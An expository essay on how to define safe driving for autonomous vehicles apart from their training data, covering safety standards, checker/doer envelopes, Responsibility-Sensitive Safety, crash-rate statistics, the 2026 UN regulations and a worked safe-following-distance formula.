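# Defining safe operation of an autonomous vehicle independently of its training data

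## How training data took the place of written safety requirements

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle that can drive itself. ANSI (2018), quoting the vocabulary of the engineering society SAE, defines its automated driving system (ADS) as the hardware and software that together perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* applies the term to Levels 3 to 5 of its scale of automation. At Level 3 a person must still take over on request. Safety is harder to ensure when no human is ready to intervene, because nobody can correct the ADS's bad decisions. The makers of an ADS also state its operational design domain (ODD), which is the roads, speeds, weather and light in which they intend it to drive. A lorry's ODD might be motorways in dry daylight.

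Much of what an ADS does depends on learned components, which engineers train on data instead of programming with explicit rules. To make a pedestrian detector, for instance, engineers collect many thousands of images in which people have drawn a box around each pedestrian, and an algorithm adjusts the detector until its boxes match theirs. The most capable perception systems are generally built this way. But safety engineers no longer have a written statement of what the component must do, which used to come first. Without one, it is not obvious what "safe" means for the vehicle, or how anyone could explain it without referring to the training data.

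### How safety engineering normally works

In conventional practice, engineers write the requirements before any software. *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (Dietterich, 2025) gives the example of a lorry on a freeway. The engineers define the ODD, then work through scenarios such as another vehicle cutting in from the left. They list the possible outcomes (a front, rear or side collision, or driving off the road) and how severe each could be. They determine what risk society will accept, which in this example is one death in 100 million hours. They then break the requirements down to subsystems and individual routines, and add protections, such as a redundant subsystem, where the analysis shows they are needed.

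Engineers draw this process as a V. The left arm runs down from the requirements through the architecture to the design of small units, the code sits at the bottom, and the right arm runs back up through the tests. Each test checks the product against the document at the same height on the left arm, so a unit test checks a unit against its design and a test of the whole vehicle checks it against the vehicle's requirements. This structure provides traceability, which means an assessor can start from a hazard and find the requirement that addresses it, the code that implements the requirement and the test that exercises the code. The right arm includes both verification, which is checking whether the vehicle meets the definition of safe operation, and validation, which is checking whether that definition is the right one.

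ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, follows the V model. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) explains how the standard also matches the effort required to the risk. Engineers set a safety goal for each hazard and give the goal an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. Every requirement derived from the goal inherits its level, which determines how rigorously engineers must develop the part that implements the requirement. For error handling in the software architecture, the standard highly recommends graceful degradation at ASIL C, and both graceful degradation and independent parallel redundancy at ASIL D. Work at the upper levels is slow and expensive, so engineers have good reason to keep the parts that need it small.

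### What learning does to the V

In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (2016), Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University and Michael Wagner tried to fit autonomous vehicles into this scheme and found five areas where it was hard to apply, including learning from examples. They observed that the training set is in effect the requirements for a learned component, and that the rule the algorithm extracts from it is the design. Engineers can review the training program like any other software, but the training data determine what the detector will do on the road.

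Their example is a pedestrian detector whose training images show few or no people in wheelchairs. It may well learn a rule that fits people on foot and misses people who are seated. In a conventional project, an assessor could notice that the requirements did not mention wheelchair users, but this detector has no written requirements to check. Testing may not reveal the fault, because developers usually test on images held back from the same collection, which have the same gap. The assessor also cannot find the fault by reading the design, which consists of a very large number of numerical weights. Koopman (2018) described these two problems as "no requirements" and "no design insight" in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a set of slides for a NASA workshop.

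The example is realistic. In *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023), Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues labelled more than 90,000 people in six common driving datasets from Europe, the United States and Asia. They had chosen the datasets partly for their diversity, including the presence of wheelchair users, but still found wheelchair users extremely underrepresented, along with children and riders of electric scooters and similar devices. These are public research datasets, and a company's private data may represent these groups better.

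*Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on four datasets, which gives more direct evidence of whom detectors miss than counting the people in a dataset. The detectors showed significant bias, worst against children, and differences between the sexes at night. Their performance was balanced across skin tones overall, although Fernández Llorca and colleagues cite an earlier count in which light-skinned people outnumbered dark-skinned people by more than three to one in part of a common American dataset. The make-up of a dataset is therefore only a rough guide to whom a detector will miss. The tests did not cover wheelchair users.

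Salay and colleagues identify more exactly where machine learning conflicts with the V model. ISO 26262 assumes that engineers can specify a component's behaviour in full and check each refinement against that specification. A training set cannot meet that assumption because it is necessarily incomplete. Training does not count as verification either. The trained model is correct by construction with respect to its training set, up to the limits of the model and the algorithm, so its agreement with the data is no evidence about anything the data left out. When a single network turns camera images into steering commands, the lower part of the V no longer applies either, because there are no separate units to specify and retraining on slightly different data can change the network's internal structure arbitrarily.

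Salay and colleagues also offer a decent defence of using training data in place of written requirements. Human categories such as "pedestrian" seem to resist definition by necessary and sufficient conditions, and people appear to need examples to grasp them. Engineers can write partial requirements, such as that a pedestrian is under nine feet tall, and use them to filter out false detections, but a full definition may not exist. If it doesn't, training data did not replace a good written requirement, because nobody could have written one. In that case, a definition of safe driving that is independent of the training data should not rely on a written description of what pedestrians look like.

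The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the specification of a learned component as a set of training examples. This set is always incomplete, since nobody can collect every combination of camera image and lidar reading. Safety then depends on smoothness, the assumption that when an input lies between two training examples, the component's response will lie between their labels. Some learning algorithms have difficulty meeting this assumption.

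### Writing requirements for the data

Koopman and Wagner thought that writing requirements for data collection would not solve the problem, because someone would then have to show that those requirements were complete. Showing this would take the same list of pedestrians, postures and circumstances whose absence caused the problem.

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) proposes that engineers write the strongest partial specification they can of each learned component's behaviour, along with a specification of its data. The National Academies also want developers to state how much data a component needs and in what ways the data must vary.

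*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a complete safety case for the pedestrian detector in SMIRK, an emergency-braking function for a simulated car. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. SMIRK's data requirements call for images of all types of pedestrian in the ODD, and of all angles from which the sensors can capture an upright pedestrian. The developers took the types from the simulator's catalogue of objects, choosing eight figures: three men and three women in different styles of dress, a child, and a male construction worker. They generated 616 scenarios for each figure, or 4,928 in all. None of the figures is seated, and the developers state that SMIRK is not designed for people who sit or lie on the road. A dataset can therefore meet all these requirements and contain no wheelchair user. SMIRK was a deliberately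 minimal demonstrator, with at most one pedestrian on an otherwise empty rural road in clear daylight, but the gap that Koopman and Wagner worried about remains, now in the catalogue rather than the images.

Road signs are a more favourable case than pedestrians because lawmakers have already catalogued the signs, and nobody has done this for pedestrians. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through a stop-sign detector under ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles. He uses the vehicle's top speed and worst-case braking to work out how far away it must recognise a stop sign, and so requires correct detection in 95% of frames within 80 metres. He turns this and two further requirements into a threshold on a standard accuracy score (a mean average precision of at least 0.90), and then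 into requirements on the data. The first requirement does not depend on the training set, and the list of signs comes from British traffic regulations.

Even here, the available data slightly changed the meaning of one requirement, which calls for equal numbers of samples for every sign in the regulations. The roughly 52,000 images, which came from German roads, included too few of certain wildlife warnings, so the worked example merged those signs into a single class. This balanced the classes, but the requirement then applied to the merged class rather than to each sign in it.

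Data requirements are still useful because an assessor who reads the word "upright" in a document can object to that restriction, which would be hard to spot in SMIRK's 185 gigabytes of images and annotations. However, the requirements only give the assessor a better description of the training data. They don't specify how the vehicle must behave near a person.

### A separate definition of "safe"

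Koopman and Wagner proposed leaving the learned behaviour alone and writing a parallel set of requirements only for safety. Other goals, such as reaching the destination smoothly and promptly, stay in the ordinary functional requirements, which for a learned driver may exist only as training data. The safety requirements are written as invariants (conditions that must always hold) and operating envelopes. Together they define "safe" relatively independently of optimal behaviour.

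A safety envelope is a written set of conditions on the vehicle's state and actions. The vehicle may optimise freely as long as it meets these conditions, but a violation requires a safety response. The simplest example is a speed limit. Koopman's slides include an 8.5-tonne autonomous vehicle from 2009, with a target speed of 80 km/h, on which enforcing the speed limit was the safety-critical function. Engineers can enforce such a limit without knowing why the planning software commands a higher speed.

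An envelope can also be deliberately crude. Koopman's method is to define regions of safe and unsafe operation, draw the safe region smaller than it really is wherever that keeps the description simple, and trigger the safety response when the vehicle leaves that region. The vehicle will sometimes brake unnecessarily, but engineers get a specification short enough to write down, trace and test under the traditional V model. This is valuable because no developer can realistically prove a learned driver safe by accumulating test miles.

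Koopman and Wagner said it remained to be shown how general the idea was. This reservation is serious. A vehicle can check a speed cap by measuring its own speed, but whether it can safely enter a busy roundabout depends on what several other people are about to do.

Koopman and Wagner proposed an architecture called a monitor/actuator pair, whose parts Koopman's later slides call the checker and the doer. The doer proposes driving actions. It can be as complex and rely as much on machine learning as its developers like, because nobody needs to trust it. The checker is simpler, conventional software that engineers build to a higher integrity level. It blocks any action that would violate the envelope, and the vehicle then turns to a fallback, such as braking, pulling over or stopping. Safety depends entirely on the checker, so developers can concentrate the expensive work at the upper ASILs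 there, whichever of several runtime architectures they choose. In 2017, Salay and colleagues similarly recommended defining an envelope of known safe behaviours and letting the learned component choose only among those.

The envelope addresses a kind of failure that older safety practice largely left out. ISO 26262 defines a hazard as a source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour, which might result from a flipped bit in a memory chip or a programmer's mistake. But a learned driving system can make a bad decision, such as pulling out in front of a cyclist, while every chip and line of code works as intended. The scope of ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) separates these causes, distinguishing "output insufficiencies" from systematic errors and random hardware errors. A checker can stop a dangerous action whatever its cause, because it checks only the action. ISO 26262 still applies in full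 to the checker's own chips and code.

### Three senses of independence

Whether such a definition is independent of the learning pipeline depends on what "independent" means. One test case is the rule in Dietterich's slides that the vehicle must keep at least two metres away from pedestrians, cyclists and stationary obstacles.

A safety requirement may count as independent of the training data if its wording doesn't refer to any dataset. The two-metre rule passes this test, so a person who had never seen the training data could have written it, and an assessor can read it and disagree with it. Some safety requirements fail even this test. SMIRK's developers required their detector to reject false positives that do not resemble the training data, which makes the training set part of the requirement itself. To meet it, they built a "safety cage" based on an anomaly detector, which is also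 a trained model.

A rule's independence from the training data may also depend on where its numbers come from. An engineer could get a two-metre passing distance from measurements of steering and braking error, from a traffic code, or from recordings of how closely human drivers pass pedestrians, quite possibly the recordings that trained the doer. The rule would read the same in each case, but a distance taken from the recordings would bring those drivers' habits back into it.

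The last sense concerns the information the vehicle uses to apply the rule on the road. A checker can keep the vehicle two metres from a pedestrian only if it has the pedestrian's position. Koopman's 2018 slides matched the stages of an autonomous vehicle's software with validation methods. They listed conventional methods for the control software and a doer and checker for planning, but only three question marks for learned perception. If the checker takes its list of pedestrians from the same detector that was trained without any examples of wheelchairs, the vehicle could pass a wheelchair user at half a metre without the checker registering a breach. An assessor could not find this problem by reading the rule alone, and would have to trace where the checker gets its pedestrian data.

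## Choosing what will count as safe driving

Before engineers can write an envelope, somebody has to decide what it should count as safe, and the industry's standards give little help with this. ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) compares this with the definitions in two other standards. ISO 21448, which covers systems that are dangerous even when they work as designed, keeps the same definition of safety. UL 4600, which is specific to autonomous vehicles, calls a vehicle safe when its risk is acceptable as defined by its safety case, so the people who write the safety case also decide what "safe" means.

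None of these definitions contains a distance, a speed or a tolerable number of deaths. A developer can fill this gap in at least five ways: by writing explicit rules, measuring the vehicle against a good human driver, counting its crashes, applying several criteria together, or leaving the definition to the training data and the results. These approaches differ in how much they depend on the learning pipeline and in when they can be applied. A checker must accept or reject an action within a fraction of a second, while crash statistics take months or years to collect.

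### Explicit rules

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a well-developed set of rules from Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents RSS as a mathematical model of safe driving. RSS requires that the vehicle never cause a collision, and that it drive cautiously enough to allow for other people's reasonable mistakes. These requirements are an interpretation of the duty of care in tort law, under which people must take reasonable care when they do something that could harm others. RSS does not use the most obvious rule, that the vehicle must never be in a collision, because a car surrounded by others on a busy motorway has nowhere to go if one of them is about to hit it.

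Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want an interpretation of the law to be sound, useful and efficiently verifiable. It is sound if it agrees with how people understand the law, and they would also like to prove that no accidents would happen if every road user followed it. It is useful if it permits reasonably agile driving, because a very timid car confuses other drivers and blocks traffic. Verification is difficult because an action that seems harmless now can lead, through other drivers' responses, to a crash much later that is the vehicle's fault. Some sensible interpretations would require the vehicle to foresee all such consequences, and nobody could prove that it had.

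Assessors can object to explicit rules before the vehicle drives, and if it later kills somebody, investigators can look for the rule it broke or the rule that wrongly allowed the action. The rules also stay the same when developers retrain the driver, because RSS makes no assumption about how the driver works. A checker can also apply a rule directly, while the other definitions must first be turned into rules.

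However, a vehicle can obey all its rules and still cause trouble that no rule covers. Koopman and Widen report that emergency responders in San Francisco recorded at least 55 incidents in which robotaxis (driverless taxis) interfered with their work, and that the fire department later reported 74. Such interference often involves no dangerous movement. A vehicle that meets a situation it cannot handle may stop, as a cautious fallback would require, and block a fire engine. An envelope defined only by distances to other road users would count this vehicle as safe. Nobody definitively showed that any of these incidents had harmed a person, but delaying a fire crew creates a real risk.

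Engineers can add a rule about emergency vehicles once somebody has noticed the problem. But the same list of incidents includes robotaxis that dragged fallen power lines down a street, and one that drove through a construction site and got stuck in wet concrete. A committee is unlikely to have thought of all these in advance, and the next list will probably be at least as long.

Like the two-metre rule, RSS is worded independently of the training data, but its parameter values and the information the vehicle uses to apply it may still depend on that data. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave the parameter values to discussion with regulators.

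### A competent and careful driver

Another approach is to ask what a good human driver would have done. This standard is short, but it covers situations that no one has listed. For example, a competent driver gives way to a fire engine and doesn't drive into wet concrete. The standard also lets an assessor judge a single incident without waiting for enough crashes to calculate a rate.

The difficulty comes when someone has to apply it. Suppose a child steps into the road in front of an autonomous vehicle that is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. To say whether a competent driver would have stopped in time, an assessor has to give this imaginary driver a reaction time and a braking strength. The following figures are invented, but plausible:

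- A driver who takes one second to react and brakes at 6 m/s² travels 13.9 metres before braking and 16.1 metres while braking, or 30 metres in all.
- A driver who takes 0.75 seconds and brakes at 7.5 m/s² needs a little over 23 metres.

If the child steps out 27 metres ahead, the quicker driver stops and the slower one hits the child at just over 20 km/h. An autonomous vehicle that hit the child at 15 km/h would have done better than one competent driver and worse than the other. Whether the vehicle meets the standard therefore depends on two numbers that the phrase "competent and careful" doesn't specify. If the manufacturer chooses those numbers, runs the calculation and announces the result, nobody has checked it independently. To repeat the calculation with other values, an assessor would need the model of the driver and the vehicle's recorded speeds and distances.

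This kind of calculation also starts too late, because it assumes that the human driver is travelling at the vehicle's speed when the child appears. A careful driver outside a school might already have slowed to 30 km/h. At that speed, even the slower of the two drivers to react would stop in about 14 metres, well short of the child. Judging a vehicle only against a model of human reactions can therefore excuse a collision that the vehicle made likely several seconds earlier by not slowing down.

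Koopman and Widen discuss a real crash that shows how much a reaction model can leave out. Another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a robotaxi, which braked aggressively but still struck them. Koopman and Widen think the robotaxi could arguably have avoided this by driving more defensively. The robotaxi then stopped, lost track of the pedestrian and decided to pull over, dragging the person underneath it. A comparison of braking performance would address only the robotaxi's initial impact with the pedestrian. The full standard of a competent and careful driver also covers what the robotaxi did next, because a driver who has just hit somebody should find out where they are before moving again.

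Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, raised the problem of measurement with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. It accepted the comparison with a hypothetical human as a foundation, but said it also needed objective criteria that manufacturers could certify against and NHTSA could check. The public may also want autonomous vehicles to be safer than human drivers. In a December 2024 Consumer Reports survey, 68% of American adults wanted stricter safety standards for autonomous vehicles than for traditional ones, and 3% wanted less strict standards.

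The wording of this standard doesn't depend on the training data, but its numbers must come from observations of people, which could be the same driving logs that trained the doer.

### Crash outcomes

A third definition, which the industry calls positive risk balance, is based on outcomes rather than on how the vehicle drives. Under this definition, an autonomous vehicle is safe if it causes less harm overall than human drivers would. Koopman and Widen describe it as the main criterion that the robotaxi companies Waymo and Cruise used when they told the public about their safety.

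The definition based on crash and mileage records is the most independent of the five. Neither its wording nor its numbers depend on the learning pipeline, and it doesn't rely on the vehicle's own perception. If the detector misses wheelchair users and the vehicle hits one, the collision still counts. The definition also measures whether anybody gets hurt, which is what people care about.

Fatal crashes are so rare that a clean test record is weak evidence of safety. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show this with a lemma. Suppose a vehicle has a small probability p (below 0.1) of a fatal accident in each hour of driving, and testers drive it for 1/p hours, long enough to expect one fatal accident on average. The probability that they see none is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 1/p times. Since 1 − p is at least e^(−2p) for such values of p, this probability is at least e^(−2), or about 13.5%.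 That is a cautious lower bound, and for the tiny values of p that apply to fatal crashes, the true figure is close to 37%. So a vehicle that isn't safe enough has a better than one in three chance of passing the test with no deaths, and that record alone couldn't distinguish it from a vehicle that never crashes.

They take the human rate to be one fatal accident per million hours of driving. At an average of 30 miles per hour, the vehicle would have to drive more than 30 million miles to show that it is as safe as a human driver. They assume that society will want machines to be a thousand times safer, with one fatal accident in a billion hours, which they compare to the probability that an aircraft's wing falls off in mid-air. Showing this would require 30 billion miles. Dietterich's lorry, with its limit of one death in 100 million hours, would require 3 billion miles at the same average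 speed.

These distances are only minimums. To reach 95% confidence, the testers must drive about three times as far without a fatal accident, because (1 − p) must be multiplied by itself roughly 3/p times before it falls to 0.05. That is 90 million miles for human parity and 90 billion for the stricter target.

How serious this problem is depends on the safety target. A fleet of 1,000 robotaxis, each driving 200 miles a day, would cover 73 million miles a year. It would reach 30 million miles in five months and 90 million in about fifteen, but would need more than 400 years to reach 30 billion. A commercial fleet can therefore hope to demonstrate human parity, though it has to carry passengers on public roads for a year or so first. It cannot demonstrate a thousandfold improvement this way.

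Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that testing must start again if a single line of the planning software changes, because nobody can know whether the change has introduced a new kind of failure. It would be fairer to say that the earlier miles become weaker evidence. If developers can show that a change affects only the windscreen wipers, the earlier record is still good evidence about braking. This is much harder to show for a learned driving system, since retraining can alter a network's internal structure arbitrarily, as Salay and colleagues pointed out. Mobileye was proposing an alternative to mileage and had some interest in making mileage look hopeless, but its argument here has become stronger as more of the driving is learned.

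Simulation may not solve this problem. Suppose a simulator predicts the accident rate of one version of the driver to within one in a billion. Developers then release a new version that has a one in 100 million chance of making a strange manoeuvre that confuses the people around it and leads to a crash. The simulated people may not respond to this manoeuvre as real people would, because the old version never made it and nobody had reason to model the response. The simulator could therefore be wrong about the new version even though it was accurate for the old one.

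A more promising reply is to count less serious crashes, which are more frequent. If crashes with injuries were a hundred times as common as fatal ones, a fleet could compare injury rates after a hundredth of the distance. This would be good evidence about injuries, but applying it to deaths assumes that the ratio of injuries to deaths is the same for the autonomous vehicle as for people, and there is no particular reason to expect that. A vehicle could avoid most of the bumps that tired or distracted people have at junctions and still fail to detect a lorry across its path at motorway speed. Koopman and Widen mention several deaths of this kind, in cars with driving automation that a human was supposed to supervise. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues have a similar worry about disengagements, when a safety driver takes over from the vehicle. The relation between near-accidents and accidents probably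 does not hold in the rare, difficult cases that kill people.

The comparison also depends on which human drivers are chosen. A robotaxi may avoid bad weather and fast roads, while the average for human drivers includes drunk drivers, old cars and icy nights. Developers can also collect easy miles on empty streets. Koopman and Widen consider the lack of a comparable baseline a serious obstacle to using positive risk balance alone. Consumer Reports wants companies to report the miles they drive with the ADS engaged, without which a count of crashes means little. It also wants them to say for each crash whether the vehicle had left its ODD and whether anyone was assisting it remotely.

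### Several criteria at once

Even a perfect comparison of crash rates wouldn't show who gets hurt. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 100 people a year, of whom 60 are in cars and 40 are on foot. Autonomous vehicles replace them and kill 70, of whom 20 are in cars and 50 are on foot. Total deaths have fallen by 30%, so the vehicles have a positive risk balance, but pedestrians are 25% more likely to die. For a group as small as wheelchair users, the risk could double or triple without visibly changing the total.

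Koopman and Widen therefore argue that being better than a human driver on average is not enough. They keep risk balance as one consideration and add several others from their earlier work, including whether the vehicle transfers risk from some people to others, drives negligently, conforms to standards and regulations, and behaves ethically and equitably.

Negligence is easiest to see when the developers intended the behaviour. One NHTSA recall covered a driving automation system that its makers had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour, in violation of traffic law. NHTSA looks for a specific behaviour or defect that it can connect to a pattern of losses, and historically it has not asked whether the vehicle saves lives overall. Similarly, twenty years of safe driving does not excuse a human driver who runs a red light. A pure risk balance, by contrast, would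 excuse the rolling stops if the vehicle's crash record were good enough.

Checking whether a vehicle conforms to safety standards can reveal careless engineering before anyone is hurt, but the standards do not all measure the same thing. In practice, companies that follow ISO 26262 examine each hazard separately and call the system safe if no single hazard carries an unreasonable risk. The standard does not explicitly require them to add up the risks, and a vehicle with hundreds of individually tolerable hazards might not be tolerable as a whole. UL 4600 strongly recommends adding up the risks, and it also counts damage to property and the environment as losses.

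The ethical criteria are harder to state precisely. A report for Germany's transport ministry proposes that a vehicle facing an unavoidable crash must not choose its victim by personal characteristics. On equity, Koopman and Widen note that 11 of the fire department's 74 incidents took place around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district of San Francisco. Because the district is also one of the busiest places in the country for emergency services, the incidents show that companies chose to test where an obstruction was most likely to matter, but not that the vehicles drove worse there. Koopman and Widen add that robotaxis might increase deaths even if they drive no worse than the average driver, by drawing passengers away from buses and trains, which are much safer than cars. No envelope on an individual vehicle could prevent those deaths.

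Using several criteria helps because each catches something the others miss, but the criteria can conflict, and the list doesn't include a way to weigh them against each other. For example, a regulator might have to decide whether to allow a vehicle that would halve total deaths but raise deaths among cyclists by 5%. Rejecting every vehicle that fails any one criterion could lead to many more deaths, while allowing trade-offs lets a developer choose the weights that suit its vehicle. It seems more reasonable to treat some criteria, such as obeying stop signs, as firm constraints and to require an open argument about the rest.

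Criteria about particular groups help keep the definition of safety independent of the training data because they expose gaps in that data that an average conceals. An assessor still has to know which groups to look at. If nobody thinks to record whether a pedestrian was using a wheelchair, the crash statistics will have the same gap as the training images.

### Leaving the definition to data and results

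The opposite view is that nobody can write down what good driving is, so developers should stop trying. They should train a network on a very large amount of driving, often a single network that turns camera images into steering commands, and judge it by how it performs. Salay and colleagues' remark that people need examples to grasp a category like "pedestrian" seems to apply even more to merging politely or reading a cyclist's intentions. The San Francisco incidents also give this view some support, because they are so varied that a list of rules looks like a poor way to anticipate them. A network that has seen enough human driving may have absorbed how people behave around power lines and wet concrete without anyone writing rules for those hazards.

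This may well be the right way to build the doer, but as a definition of safety it has the same weakness as testing the pedestrian detector on images from its own collection. If the people in the recordings roll through stop signs, a network that copies them will pass the comparison. Only driving results can then show whether the network is safe, so the estimates of 30 million and 30 billion miles apply in full, and each round of training produces a new driver to test. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also object that a system developed through data offers little explanation of its actions. The definition fails all three senses of independence if it rests on the data, and it becomes the crash-outcome definition again if it rests only on results.

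A safety rule only needs to rule out some bad driving, but the argument also assumes that it must describe good driving. One of Koopman and Widen's cases is a robotaxi that crashed into an articulated bus, the long kind with a pivot in the middle. The robotaxi had detected the back half of the bus, but its tracking software ignored that detection in favour of the front half. A crude rule against driving into any space where a sensor detects a solid object would have covered the case, even if the person who wrote it had never heard of an articulated bus.

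### What the United Nations adopted in 2026

On 24 June 2026 the United Nations' forum for vehicle regulations, known as WP.29, adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. The rules come in two texts because countries belong to two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

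The central principle is that an ADS must be at least as safe as a reference driver, a competent and careful human, according to *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026), a summary by the law firm Shoosmiths. The ADS must also not create unreasonable risk. The manufacturer must operate a safety management system, a set of company processes for finding and controlling risks throughout the vehicle's life, and present a safety case with evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads. After approval, it must keep monitoring its vehicles and report safety-related incidents, and the vehicles must record the data investigators would need.

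The draft of the global regulation also sets requirements for the driving itself, but none of them are quantitative. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), another law firm's analysis, quotes one: "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". If a collision is unavoidable, the ADS must aim to make it less severe. The lack of numbers was deliberate. In a record of WP.29's March session, reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the co-chair of the drafting group explained that the texts rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests.

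Several considerations support this choice. The texts have to work under different legal systems, and Sidley notes that they leave each jurisdiction some room in how to apply them. They also have to cover different technologies and vehicles, from small cars to buses and lorries. The European Union had already reached a similar conclusion in its earlier rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex. Those rules include performance requirements and tests, but because automated driving is so complex, they also require the manufacturer to provide documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable risk. The mileage lemma suggests a further reason, since no manufacturer could establish a convincing fatality rate before approval, even though that is the number people would most like to see.

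The drawback of this flexibility is that much depends on who examines the safety case. Consumer Reports warned NHTSA that without independent assessment, safety cases could become unreviewed self-attestations, with the manufacturer alone deciding whether its vehicle is safe enough. An assessor would have to work out whether the manufacturer had defined safety by an envelope, a simulated human driver or its crash record, and where its numbers came from.

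The United Nations (2026) sent the treaty's members formal notice of Regulation No. 185 on 30 July, and they have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will be adopted and enter into force on the same day, about 30 January 2027. Reports differ about when the rules take effect. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected them to enter into force in roughly a month. In *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), CLEPA, the European association of car-parts suppliers, expected implementation around late 2026 or early 2027.

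The global technical regulation has no such date. As NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains, the vote establishes the regulation, and each country then begins its own process to decide how much of it to put into national law. A country that decides it cannot adopt the regulation must notify WP.29 in writing. Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't write the text into its regulations, though the text may still influence American regulators. China's representative told the drafting group in January that her country's regulation builds on the draft and adds more detailed provisions.

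The requirements are also still developing. Officials are preparing a guidance document to explain them, and planned to submit a refined version for the September 2026 session, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026). A work plan listed by GlobalAutoRegs includes at least two rounds of amendments, with the final proposals due by January 2029.

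GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* summarises a proposal to stop listing "collision" as an example of a failure to meet the requirements, because some collisions are caused by other people and some are unavoidable, as when someone suddenly appears in the road. The engineering society SAE suggested in May 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), that the manufacturer should have to find the root cause of any collision an ADS has during approval testing and, if the ADS contributed, show that it had dealt with the problem. Under both proposals, investigators would decide the cause after a crash, whereas a checker has to decide beforehand, from positions and speeds alone, whether the action it is about to allow would put the vehicle at fault.

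## Writing a safety envelope for following another car

RSS starts with a case in which a checker can make that decision with very little information. One car follows another in a single lane, and neither can steer around the other. Drivers already know the rule, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues phrase as "Do not hit someone from behind."

A checker cannot use this rule as it stands, because nobody can tell that the follower has broken it until the cars collide. The rule can also assign blame to the wrong car. If two cars are crawling up a hill and the front car rolls back into the other, most people would blame the front car. RSS treats rolling back and reversing as separate cases, so its basic case assumes that cars only move forwards.

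German traffic law offers a more useful wording. As *SanDRA* (2025) translates it, the distance to the vehicle ahead must generally be large enough for the follower to stop safely even if that vehicle brakes suddenly. The rule applies to the current gap, which the follower can measure before anything goes wrong. Checking compliance still requires knowing how hard the front car might brake, how long the follower takes to react, and how hard the follower will then brake.

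### Defining the safe distance

RSS answers these questions by fixing a worst case. The front car brakes at up to some maximum rate until it stops. The follower takes a moment to respond, and may be speeding up during that moment. It then brakes at no less than some minimum rate until it has stopped too. The gap is safe if the cars would not collide even then. The calculation uses these quantities:

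- v is the follower's speed and u is the front car's speed at the moment of the check.
- ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the follower's response time.
- a is the most the follower may accelerate during the response time.
- b is the least the follower will brake after the response time.
- B is the most the front car will brake.
- d is the minimum safe distance, from the follower's front bumper to the front car's rear bumper.

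Researchers interpret b in two ways. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, treat it as the least braking the follower can deliver in an emergency stop. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, treats it as the hardest braking that is still comfortable, so that a follower at a safe distance never needs an emergency stop. The algebra is the same either way, but whoever writes the envelope has to say whether b is a property of the car or a limit chosen for passenger comfort.

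### Deriving the formula

During the response time, the follower covers vρ metres at its original speed and up to ½aρ² more by accelerating. By the end of that time its speed has risen to v + aρ.

The follower then brakes at rate b. A car that slows steadily from speed s to zero at this rate takes s/b seconds, and its average speed is half of s, so it covers s²/2b metres. The follower starts braking at speed v + aρ, so its braking distance is (v + aρ)²/2b metres. By the same reasoning, the front car covers u²/2B metres before it stops.

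The follower starts d metres behind, so it stops short of the front car if the distance it covers is less than d plus the distance the front car covers. The borderline value is:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B

At this distance the bumpers would just touch, so the real gap has to be slightly larger. If the front car is much faster than the follower, the right-hand side can be negative, in which case d is zero.

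Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The follower takes 0.5 seconds to respond, accelerates at no more than 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s².

- In the response time, the follower covers 15 metres plus 0.25 metres and reaches 31 m/s.
- While braking, it covers 31²/8, or 120.1 metres, which makes 135.4 metres in all.
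- The front car covers 30²/16, or 56.3 metres.
- The minimum safe distance is the difference, about 79.1 metres.

At 30 m/s the follower takes 2.6 seconds to cover that distance. Mobileye compares its formula with the "two-second rule" that new drivers learn, which gives 60 metres at this speed. When both cars are travelling at 10 m/s, the formula gives 14.1 metres, or 1.4 seconds, while the two-second rule gives 20 metres. With these settings, a two-second gap is too short on a motorway and longer than necessary in town, because braking distances grow with the square of the speed.

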